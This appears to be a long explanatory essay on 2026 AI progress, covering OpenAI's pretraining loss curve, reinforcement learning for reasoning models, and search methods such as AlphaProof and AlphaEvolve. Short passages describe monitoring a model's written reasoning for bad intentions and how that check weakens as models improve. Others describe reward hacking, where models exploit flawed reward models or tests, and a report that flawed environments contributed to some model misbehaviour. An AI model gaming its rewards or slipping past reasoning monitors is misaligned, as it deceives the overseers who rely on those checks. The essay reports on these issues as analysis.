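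Large runs can fail in many ways. Patel and Han mention that the signals that adjust a model's parameters can explode or vanish, and chips can run out of memory or bandwidth. They think better model designs help mainly by removing such obstacles, which lets a lab use more compute. A lab that removes several at once could well see loss drop suddenly after a long flat stretch.

gw doesn't claim that this is definitely what happened, only that other explanations have to beat it, and criticizes METR for leaving it out. Pachocki's explanation is similar. In a footnote reported by 日本時事新聞, he attributes most of the acceleration to long-term investment in research and compute. He knows what OpenAI did, as gw doesn't, but the footnote does not settle how much came from better methods and how much from bigger runs. The difference matters for the future. A backlog of ideas runs out, whereas a lab can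 keep adding compute for as long as it can pay for it. The loss fell by 0.045 between July and September and by 0.022 between September and November, which might be a first sign of slowing, except that the internal model is already another 0.029 lower.

AI contributed little to the fall in loss, at least as a source of ideas. When OpenAI asked its pretraining staff which ideas had mattered for GPT-6 Astra, they named only ideas that people had come up with. By that model, the loss had already fallen by 0.105, out of a total fall of 0.127 from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, staff said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and some said it had supplied important insights. Pachocki also acknowledges that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models.

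The effect of better data is harder to assess. Better data was the largest source of gains in the small models that Patel and Han trained, and Raschka expects some future progress from dull work such as deciding how much code to include in the training data. But OpenAI tests its models on code. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that recent models have trained on more code, so they may have become better at predicting code without becoming better at predicting everything else.

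Ivanov partly tests this objection in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and measured their base models' losses on web text, code and a mixture of other material, all newer than the models' training data. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, and his main results hardly depended on which he used. So, at least among open-weight models, those that predict code better usually predict prose better too. But he could not run OpenAI's models on his texts, and OpenAI's own codebase is a narrower sample than any of his, so some of the 2026 fall may be a gain in coding alone.

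Ord also suspected that the shape of the whole curve was a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that the test text is small. Don't Worry About the Vase calls an artefact possible but unlikely. OpenAI used the same text for all the models, so an unlucky sample should affect their losses similarly, and chance is a poor explanation for five consecutive releases each setting a new low.

A change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, could distort the losses more. OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that the published losses don't correct for it. The new tokenizer has about twice as many possible tokens, including longer ones, so the same code needs fewer of them. But each is harder to predict, which raises the average loss per token even if the model is equally good. Suppose the new tokenizer needs 5% fewer tokens for OpenAI's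 code. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would then correspond to 0.859 in the old tokens (0.904 × 0.95), a clear improvement on GPT-4 Turbo's 0.909. In that case, the flat years might have begun a year later than they seem to. But the switch can't explain why the loss hardly moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, or why it fell afterwards, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again in 2026.

The best explanation is still that OpenAI repaired and enlarged its training runs. That accounts for both the flat years and the fall, and the company's chief scientist and president have said much the same.

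### Why test scores show no matching break

If base models suddenly began to improve much faster in early 2026, test scores should have risen faster too. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI computes by combining many benchmarks into one score, shows no such change. In the eight months from o3 to GPT-5.2, OpenAI's ECI score rose from 147 to 154, while the loss fell by 0.014. In the four months from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, the score rose from 154 to 159 and the loss fell by 0.040. The loss fell about five times as fast in the second period as in the first, but the score rose only about a third faster, a difference well within the margins of error.

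Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed an explanation on 5 December 2026. As Techkoll reports, they think that models also differ in how effectively they use many output tokens, for instance by reasoning at length before answering. The loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, so it misses this ability. The ECI and METR's own capability index let models write as much as they need, so this ability raises their scores. Progress at OpenAI may have come from different mixtures of the two abilities at different times. Scores could then rise steadily, first through better use of long answers while the base models stood still, and later through better base models.

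METR published this finding as a research note, which gets less review than its reports and doesn't necessarily represent the organisation's view. But the timing supports the finding, since Epoch AI found that an earlier speed-up in the ECI roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. Ivanov's analysis of open-weight models also supports it. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI from its base model's loss and its release date. If two models have the same loss, the predicted ECI is 6.9 points higher for the one released a year later. The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of their progress came from something other than lower loss.

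Pretraining and reinforcement learning also both contribute to what models can do. OpenAI labelled its chart with abilities at different loss values, including useful programming at 0.871, expert cybersecurity at 0.828 and solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics at 0.761. Those models were also trained with reinforcement learning, so the labels do not show that lower loss alone produced the abilities.

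### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan published Anthropic's losses in reply to Pachocki. METR then updated its analysis, and Techkoll summarizes the comparison. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than at OpenAI, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two labs used different test texts, so the curves can't show which lab has the better base models, but their shapes can still be compared. If a lack of text or some limit of the method had caused OpenAI's flat years, Anthropic should have had the same problem.

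Ivanov's figures suggest that pretraining did not stall for makers of open-weight models either. If 6.9 of the 13.3 points a year came from other sources, the remaining 6.4 accompanied falling loss, in a period that includes most of 2025. On this evidence, the stall was mainly OpenAI's. Don't Worry About the Vase has called on Google to publish its loss figures too, which would be a useful check, since the evidence so far covers only two labs and a set of open-weight models.

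OpenAI had set the pace for years and its models were the ones people compared, so its trouble was easy to mistake for a general limit. Its gains in capability can be misread the same way. In the running notes *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist found that OpenAI's ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Because OpenAI sped up first and became the frontier for a while, its acceleration looked like everyone's. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning also caused Anthropic's acceleration, a year later. If so, Anthropic improved its base models steadily and added reasoning late, while OpenAI did the reverse.

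### A limit on loss

Pachocki published OpenAI's losses to propose a safety measure. OpenAI looks for signs of bad intentions by reading the reasoning that its models write out before they answer. It found that models with lower loss can solve more problems without writing anything out, so this check becomes less reliable as pretraining improves. Pachocki wants frontier labs to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and to promise not to cross a limit until they reach a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring their models, such as finding a method that can replace reading the reasoning.

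Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, although he can't say which. Before anyone uses a model in that range, he wants the labs to agree on how to evaluate models, how to look for flaws in the argument that a model is safe, and what to disclose. They may have little time, because the internal model's loss is already 0.732, and at METR's rate of 0.156 a year OpenAI would reach 0.70 in two and a half months. Pachocki didn't give a value for the first limit, or say who would check the measurements or what would happen to a lab that broke its promise.

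Labs can get around a limit on training compute by making their methods more efficient, but that wouldn't get them around a limit on loss. A limit on loss also doesn't become obsolete the way benchmarks do. But labs with different tokenizers and data can't directly compare their losses, and a lab could raise its loss on purpose. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z has an infinite loss on any text that contains one, yet it can be arbitrarily capable. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. That makes it hard to know where to set a limit.

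Kaplan, who values loss as a research tool, objected that it misses much of what makes models capable. Large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved ECI scores but barely changed loss. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, although o3 was far more capable. If a limit prevented labs from lowering their loss further, they would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. They could also develop better training methods to use once the limit rises.

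Ivanov estimates that a limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress, with a plausible range from 35% to 75% of the present speed. This assumes that his result for open-weight models also holds for the frontier labs, which he considers far from certain. The models he studied come from a period when labs were free to improve pretraining and reinforcement learning side by side. Under a limit, labs would move people and compute into reinforcement learning, as Kaplan expects, and progress would probably slow by less than half.

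## What reinforcement learning added to language models

The details of reinforcement learning explain why it can add so much capability while the loss barely changes, and why its gains depend on the base model.

### One training step

The Chinese company DeepSeek described its method in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A step starts with a problem that has a known answer or a set of tests. The model writes several attempts, which differ because it picks each token partly at random. An automatic check then compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the code against the tests, and gives the attempt a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. (DeepSeek also rewarded the model for separating its reasoning from its answer, which the example below leaves out.)

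The training program then compares each attempt with the others in its group:

score = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards in the group

Suppose the model makes 8 attempts and 2 are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct attempt scores (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one scores (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. The program adjusts the parameters to make every token in the two correct attempts more likely and every token in the other six less likely. It limits how much a single update can change the model, and it penalizes the model for differing too much from an earlier copy of itself.

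A rare success counts for more. If only 1 of the 8 attempts is correct, it scores +2.65 and the others −0.38. But if all 8 fail, every reward equals the average, every score is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens if all 8 succeed. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt, the chance of getting a useful mixture is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

which is about 90% when p is 25%, 8% when p is 1%, and less than 0.1% when p is 1 in 10,000. So the method works best on problems that the model already solves some of the time, and a better base model has more of these.

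DeepSeek used 32 problems per step and 16 attempts at each. Over 10,400 steps, that comes to about 5.3 million attempts.

### What o1, R1 and o3 gained

OpenAI's o1 was the first public evidence that this kind of training worked on a large scale. OpenAI announced the model in September 2024 and reported that it solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. OpenAI published few details of the training.

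DeepSeek showed in January 2025 how another lab could get a similar result. It applied reinforcement learning directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first training it on worked examples, because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried. During training, the resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the same AIME problems, and its answers grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. It began to check its work and look for other approaches, and at one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often. Nobody had written these habits into the training, though the base model had presumably been trained on plenty of text in which people correct themselves.

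R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To fix this, DeepSeek first trained the finished model, R1, on thousands of readable examples, then alternated between reinforcement learning and training on selected answers. It also rewarded R1 for keeping to one language, which made its reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered its performance.

In December 2024 OpenAI previewed o3, which scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles meant to test adaptation to unfamiliar tasks. Scores had taken four years to rise from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o. François Chollet, a co-founder of the ARC Prize, called o3's result a "step-function increase" (quoted in Willison, 2024). But OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles, so part of the gain may have come from familiarity with the format.

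The best comparison uses many tests and holds the quality of the base model roughly constant. Kaplan made one in December 2026 by combining OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
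| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, although their losses were almost the same. Ivanov found that the best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, a rate at which a 22-point gain would take about 20 months. GPT-4.5 had a much better base model than GPT-4o but no reasoning training, and it scored only 10 points higher. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

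Anthropic's choice of benchmarks doesn't seem to explain the result, since o1 scores 142.7 and o3 scores 147.1 on Epoch AI's public index. But reinforcement learning may not have produced all 22 points. OpenAI says it uses reinforcement learning to train its o-series models to reason, and AI Futures Project guesses in *Making sense of OpenAI's models* that the company also fine-tuned them on high-quality data. The reasoning models also write much longer answers, and Epoch AI estimates that longer answers accounted for about half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain. o3 has the same published loss as GPT-4.1, so it may share that model's base rather than GPT-4o's. GPT-4o and o1 are a cleaner comparison, and they differ by 15.5 points.

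### New ability or more reliable ability

A model that goes from 15.6% to 77.9% may have learned to solve problems that were beyond it. Or it may have become reliable at problems that it could already solve on a lucky attempt. To tell these apart, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt,

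pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model solves a problem on 2% of its attempts, its pass@1 on that problem is 2%, but its pass@128, the chance that at least one of 128 attempts succeeds, is about 92%. If reinforcement learning only makes solutions the model can already find more likely, it should raise pass@1 a lot and pass@128 very little.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion on six sets of problems, ranging from school arithmetic to the AIME. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every set as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts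 at Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version. On the AIME, another trained model led its base model by nearly 30% with few attempts, but the base model overtook it with more attempts.

Training can make a model more likely to solve a problem on a single attempt (pass@1) while reducing the share of problems it solves at least once in many attempts (pass@128, for 128 attempts). In a hypothetical example with two problems, the base model solves the first 30% of the time and the second 2% of the time. Training raises the first rate to 90% but makes the model rely so heavily on one approach that it never solves the second. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, while average pass@128 falls from about 96% to 50%. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern, with pass@1 rising and pass@256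 falling during training.

With hundreds of attempts, a model might also reach the right number by bad reasoning. So Yue and colleagues read the solutions to school arithmetic problems that each model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. Given enough attempts, base models also overtook trained ones in programming, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck. The base models evidently had the ability, at least on these tests.

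Yue and colleagues studied small training runs, though. One of the programming models had trained for 832 steps on 12,000 problems. The researchers suggested that more training, or training in which a model acts over many turns, might produce new abilities.

In *ProRL* (2025), an NVIDIA project, Liu, Diao and colleagues tested longer training. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. To keep its attempts varied, they penalized drift from an earlier copy of the model and periodically replaced that copy. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The range of problems the model could solve grew most where the starting model was weak and only a little where it was already good, mostly in mathematics. That may be why Yue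 and colleagues, who concentrated on mathematics, saw no such growth. The result may not carry over to a frontier model, because a very small model has more room to improve and this one had already trained on R1's solutions.

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) addressed the cause of the limit, the problems on which every attempt fails. They used five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. Each model attempted each training problem up to 256 times, and they sorted the problems by how many attempts the model needed. For each model, they picked 10 problems it could barely solve and 10 just out of its reach, had a teacher model write solutions, and trained the model briefly on those solutions. They then applied ordinary reinforcement learning, and repeated the whole cycle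 three times.

Averaged over two years of the AIME and a set of 500 competition problems, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points compared with the base models, while the version with a teacher raised it by 9.8 points. Yue's finding therefore still held for the ordinary method a year later, but about 60 well-chosen problems with solutions were enough to exceed the limit Yue found. The new methods of reasoning came from the teacher, and Yue and colleagues had already found that a model can learn new reasoning by training on a stronger model's solutions. A frontier lab often has no stronger model to copy, so it would have to get the solutions from human experts or from very long searches by its own models.

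This research supports Pachocki's view that other methods mostly harness the intelligence that pretraining produces. But making a model more reliable can still be a major improvement. The agent in the earlier example, which has to get 100 steps right in a row, finishes about 90% of its tasks if it gets each step right 99.9% of the time. A base model that gets each step right 90% of the time would finish about 1 in 38,000, so even with 256 attempts it would almost always fail to complete the task, although it is capable of every step. This kind of gain matters a great deal for agents that work for hours, but pass@k on short competition problems can't measure it.

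### How the gains grow with compute

A model can learn from every token in pretraining, but in reinforcement learning a whole attempt produces a single result, correct or incorrect, which carries at most one bit of information. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, applies this comparison to long tasks. OpenAI's o3 succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take people an hour and a half, and Ord guesses that it wrote around a million tokens on each. Training on such tasks would yield less than one bit per million tokens, on the order of a millionth of what pretraining offers. R1-Zero's 9,000-token answers yielded much more, up to about 110 bits per million tokens.

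The efficiency therefore falls as tasks get longer, and labs want their models to do long tasks. But a bit about whether a program works is far more useful to a programmer than a typical bit of web text, much of which concerns the choice between two equally good words. The correct-or-incorrect results in R1-Zero's training total at most 5.3 million bits, less than 700 kilobytes, yet training on them raised its AIME score by 62 percentage points. So little information could hardly have taught the model mathematics from scratch, but it could teach the model which of its existing habits to use, which again fits what Yue and colleagues found.

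Ord has also used OpenAI's charts for o1 to compare adding compute during reinforcement learning with adding it at answer time. By his reading, a lab would have to increase reinforcement learning compute about 10,000-fold to raise the score as much as a 100-fold increase at answer time would. He thinks the training helps mainly by enabling models to make good use of longer reasoning, and that it does less for answers of a fixed length. The ratio is rough because the charts cover only one model and one mathematics test, and their compute axis lacks exact values.

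The most systematic published experiments are those of Khatri, Madaan and colleagues in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), which used more than 400,000 hours of graphics-chip time. They found that a model's success rate on held-out problems follows an S-shaped curve:

success rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)ᴮ)

R₀ is the rate before training, A is the ceiling, C is the compute spent so far, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With B equal to 1, a model that starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60% reaches 40% at C = M. Ten times as much compute takes it to 56%, and another tenfold increase takes it only to 59.6%. On a chart with a logarithmic compute axis, the middle of this curve looks almost straight, so a lab at that stage of training could easily expect the gains to continue longer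 than they will.

Khatri and colleagues used the curve to predict the results of a run of 100,000 chip-hours from its early stages. Many popular refinements mainly changed how quickly a model approached its ceiling, but some choices raised the ceiling. Their recipe, ScaleRL, combines the choices that worked best. A larger starting model also had a higher ceiling, and it overtook a model with 8 billion parameters using about a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. If frontier models behave similarly, a lab that has used up most of the gain from reinforcement learning on one base model can get more by pretraining a better one.

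### Was it a one-time catch-up?

In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* argued that the rapid progress since 2024 would soon slow. Reinforcement learning started as a tiny part of the compute budget, so labs could increase it very quickly without spending much more in total. Once it takes a large share, it can grow only as fast as the whole budget.

Suppose the total compute budget grows fourfold each year and reinforcement learning's share of it rises from 1% to 50% in two years. Compute for reinforcement learning then grows 800-fold, or about 28-fold a year. Once the share stops rising, that compute grows fourfold a year. If each multiplication of compute by the same factor brings the same gain, gains from reinforcement learning slow to about 40% of their earlier pace. They would slow further if models were also nearing the ceiling of an S-shaped curve.

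The essay predicted that the slowdown would come in 2026 or 2027. It measured progress by METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon had been doubling about every 3.5 months, compared with every 7 months before. Two years at the faster pace would make it about ten times as long as it would otherwise have been, so even a temporary acceleration would put models about two years ahead of the old trend. A commenter thought the slowdown had already begun, arguing that at an 80% success rate, progress looked flat after GPT-4, fast while labs scaled up reinforcement learning, and back to its old pace after o3.

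OpenAI's results up to the end of 2025 offer a fairly clean test of what reinforcement learning added, because the company's main base models were hardly improving. Before reasoning models, Epoch AI's public score rose only from 126.2 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 127.6 for GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024. The jump to o1 was faster than anything that followed it, but later training still added a lot. From o3 to GPT-5.2, the score rose by about 10 points a year while the loss stayed almost flat. If the jump to o1 had been the whole benefit, progress should have slowed to its earlier pace. The scores have margins of error of several points, but a difference in pace this large is unlikely to be noise.

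That result doesn't refute the catch-up argument, since reinforcement learning may still have been gaining share throughout 2025. The real test is 2026, but the evidence for that year is harder to interpret. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, so the predicted slowdown in overall progress had not arrived. But Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's pretraining had also sped up by then, and better base models could have hidden a decline in what reinforcement learning was adding. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, the rise in OpenAI's ECI score sped up much less than the fall in its loss, as one would expect if reinforcement learning was adding less. This is only a hint of a decline, because the margins of error are wide.

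The evidence from open-weight models is also inconclusive. Ivanov found a yearly gain at equal loss, which shows that progress from other sources continued after the first reasoning models. But Ivanov fitted one constant rate to the whole period, which can't show whether the gains were shrinking towards the end.

Nostalgebraist found a single speed-up at OpenAI, and later at Anthropic, which fits one part of the argument well. But both labs seem to have kept their new pace afterwards, though the data are sparse. If they had only been catching up, they would have returned to their old pace.

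The arithmetic about shares of compute is sound. But whether progress slows also depends on how fast labs improve their methods, the problems they train models on and their base models in the meantime, and the argument treats all of these as minor. Outsiders also can't tell how much further labs can raise reinforcement learning's share of compute. When Anthropic disclosed how little compute most of its 2026 models had needed, it did not give the share that went to reinforcement learning. Labs will eventually lose the ability to multiply this compute with little increase in total compute, if they haven't already. Overall progress would probably fall back to its pace before 2024 only if base models stopped improving too.

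### Where no program can check the answer

A program can check a number or run a piece of code, but it can't judge the quality of an essay or of advice to a friend. For tasks like writing and giving advice, labs usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers a judge would prefer. They then use its prediction as the reward.

DeepSeek built a reward model for R1 from 66,000 pairs of answers. It had its own model, DeepSeek-V3, compare each pair four times with the answers in random order, and kept only the pairs with a clear winner. It also made sure preferred and rejected answers were about equally long, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to favour long ones. A separate model, trained on 106,000 examples labelled safe or unsafe, scored answers for safety.

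Reward models make mistakes, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to exploit them. If a reward model gives high scores to confident answers, the trained model becomes more confident whether or not it is right. Researchers call this reward hacking. DeepSeek saw enough of it to avoid reward models when training on mathematics and programming. In R1's final round of 1,700 steps, it used preference rewards only in the last 400, because more steps with them could lead to reward hacking. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), since updated to cover R1, adds that these rewards became workable only after earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid. A lab can run millions of attempts against a reliable check, but with a reward model it has to stop early, which limits how much it can gain from more compute.

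This is probably one reason reasoning models improved much more at mathematics than at fiction. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it measured may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to verify, since most of its evidence comes from programming and mathematics. Reasoning learned on checkable problems may carry over to other work, but the benchmarks in these comparisons provide little evidence of how much.

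Automatic checks can be wrong as well. For example, a programming test may accept code that handles only the tested cases, and the model then learns to write such code. Anthropic has thousands of training environments, each with its own tasks and checks. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), the company has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some of the recent incidents in which its models misbehaved.

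## What more attempts and longer reasoning buy

After a model has been trained with reinforcement learning, people can still spend more compute on each question. The simplest way is to let the model write a longer chain of steps before it gives a single answer. The model can correct itself along the way, but it may also build on an early mistake, and it has to judge when it has finished. In tests published in July 2026, METR had to nudge its agents to keep going because they often stopped without trying very hard. A model can also read only a limited amount of text at once, so on long tasks it has to replace its earlier steps with a summary, which loses detail.

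Voting among many independent attempts works when the correct answers agree and the wrong ones differ from one another. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, more attempts make the wrong answer more likely to win. Voting also fails for essays, proofs and programs, because two good ones are almost never identical.

With a verifier, a single success is enough. Setting pass@k to 90% and solving for k gives the number of attempts that a model needs if each one succeeds with probability p:

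attempts = ln(0.1) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For a 90% chance of at least one success, a model that succeeds 10% of the time needs 22 independent attempts, and one that succeeds 1% of the time needs 230. A better base model therefore needs fewer attempts, though each may cost more. A METR note on ways to measure ability (2026) calculates the average cost of a correct answer by dividing the cost of one attempt by its chance of success. If attempts cost $1 and succeed 1% of the time, a correct answer costs $100 on average. A better model that costs $3 per attempt but succeeds 10% of the time reduces that to $30.

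The gains from better models and from more spending on search multiply. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, it has about a 2% chance of success in 22 attempts. A model that is ten times as likely to succeed on each attempt raises this to about 20%, and so do ten times as many attempts. Both together raise it to about 90%.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that p is above zero. In practice, p varies widely between problems, so the gains shrink as the number of attempts grows. AlphaCode, an early programming system from DeepMind, solved almost none of its test problems with one attempt, over 15% with 1,000 attempts and over 30% with a million. The second thousandfold increase added about as many solved problems as the first, but it took a thousand times as many additional attempts.

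### Why the verifier matters so much

Suppose a model has made 230 attempts at a problem it solves 1% of the time. Two or three of them are probably correct. Someone who can't tell which and picks one at random will be right 1% of the time, the same as if the model had made a single attempt.

A mediocre verifier helps less than one might expect. If it accepts every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones, it will accept about 2 correct answers and 11 wrong ones from the 230 attempts, so an accepted answer has only about a 17% chance of being correct. Making 23,000 attempts doesn't raise that chance, because accepted wrong answers increase as fast as correct ones. To raise it above 90%, the verifier would have to accept no more than about one in 1,000 wrong answers.

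Real systems show the same ceiling. In a 2024 study that METR quotes, Brown and colleagues found that the share of problems with at least one correct attempt kept rising as they increased the number of attempts by four orders of magnitude. But where they had no automatic verifier, voting and reward models stopped improving after several hundred attempts because these methods couldn't pick out the additional correct answers the model was producing.

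### AlphaProof: searching one step at a time

When a verifier can check single steps, a system can use tree search, which explores partial solutions and drops the bad ones early. The problem must divide into steps, and the system needs a way to estimate which partial solutions are promising. A successful search returns a complete path to a solution. If the estimates are poor, there are too many possibilities to search, as Lighthill warned in 1973.

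*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a system that searches for proofs of mathematical statements written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A network with 3 billion parameters reads what is known and what remains to be shown at the current point in the proof. It suggests several next steps and estimates how many more the proof will need. Lean tries the suggested steps and rejects the invalid ones, and the search continues from the most promising new states. If a step splits the goal into parts, the system has to prove all of them. It outputs a proof only if Lean has checked it in full.

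AlphaProof's network first learned from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, and then from human proofs in Lean. Another model translated about a million problems written in ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements, which AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove. Mistranslations did little harm, since AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the resulting statements. After each round of attempts, the network trained on the proofs the search had found.

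For very hard problems, AlphaProof can keep learning while it works on the question. It generates many variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and trains on those until it can solve the original. Hubert and colleagues measured the share of problems solved at four levels of compute, counted in time on one of Google's AI chips (TPUs):

| Compute per problem | Method | Past olympiad problems | Putnam problems (university level) |
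|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | Tree search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 hours | Tree search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 days | Training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 days | Training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

From top to bottom, compute rises 360,000-fold and the olympiad score rises by 25 percentage points, or about 4.5 points for every tenfold increase in compute. That rate hardly changes across the range.

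At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, after training on variants of each for two to three days. A separate system solved the geometry problem, and their combined score was one point short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean. Some problems required an answer as well as a proof, so a language model guessed hundreds of answers and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. AlphaProof solved neither of the two combinatorics problems. Even with 500 days of compute, it solved only 20% of past olympiad problems in combinatorics, compared with 76% in number theory, so more compute does not make up for every weakness equally.

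### AlphaEvolve: improving earlier attempts

When a model makes independent attempts, nothing it learns from a failed one carries over to the next. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve keeps the best attempts and tries to improve them. The user supplies a starting program and a function that scores any program automatically. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which the system picks a high-scoring program from its database, along with a few others as inspiration, and asks a language model for a change. It then applies the change, runs the new program, and stores it with its score. A small, fast model suggests most of the changes, and a larger one occasionally suggests better ones. The system runs easy tests first so that it spends little time on bad programs.

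The program that AlphaEvolve improves is often itself a search method. It might get 1,000 seconds to improve on the best mathematical object found so far. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that this helps because the expensive language model only has to design a search strategy, which ordinary computers can then run cheaply.

AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best method, from 1969, needed 49. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of the computing capacity in Google's data centres.

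Keeping earlier attempts helps produce results like the matrix one, which needed 15 successive changes to the starting program. Suppose each useful change has a 10% chance of appearing in any one attempt. A single attempt would contain all 15 about once in a million billion times, while a system that keeps each improvement would need about 10 attempts per change, or 150 in total. Real problems are harder, since some changes help only in combination. Still, when Novikov and colleagues gave the model the same starting program every time instead of letting it build on earlier attempts, results were clearly worse for the same compute. Results were also worse with only a small language model, which is further evidence that the benefits of better models and more search multiply.

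AlphaEvolve only works when results can be scored automatically, which rules out most laboratory work. Even with a score, it can run short of ideas. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) describes this problem in broader scientific fields, where the possibilities are practically endless and the quality of the model's ideas limits progress. A version that researched each topic first and used a second agent to fix code errors did clearly better than AlphaEvolve's method alone.

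### What general models do with a larger budget

AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve are specialized systems. The best evidence on general models comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested up to 12 models from April 2025 to April 2026 on seven benchmarks. Each attempt was allowed 5 million to 100 million tokens, far more than usual, and on five of the benchmarks a model could submit up to 999 answers. These five tests had two versions, one with feedback on whether each answer was correct and one with no feedback.

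Scores kept rising well beyond the usual token budgets in research-level mathematics, command-line tasks and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, but gains were smaller elsewhere. Separate attempts helped most on questions that a model can answer without tools. They helped least on tasks where it has to work in a software environment, presumably because each new attempt has to start from scratch. With large budgets, newer models usually did better than older ones, mainly because they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably, not because they used fewer tokens. In cybersecurity, AISI found that models released since November 2025 could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens.

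Some of these gains depend on feedback that users won't have. A model that is told whether its answer to an exam question is correct can keep guessing, but in real use nobody has the answer key. McFadyen and colleagues found that this feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam and on a set of software engineering tasks. The feedback is more realistic for software, because programmers can often write tests.

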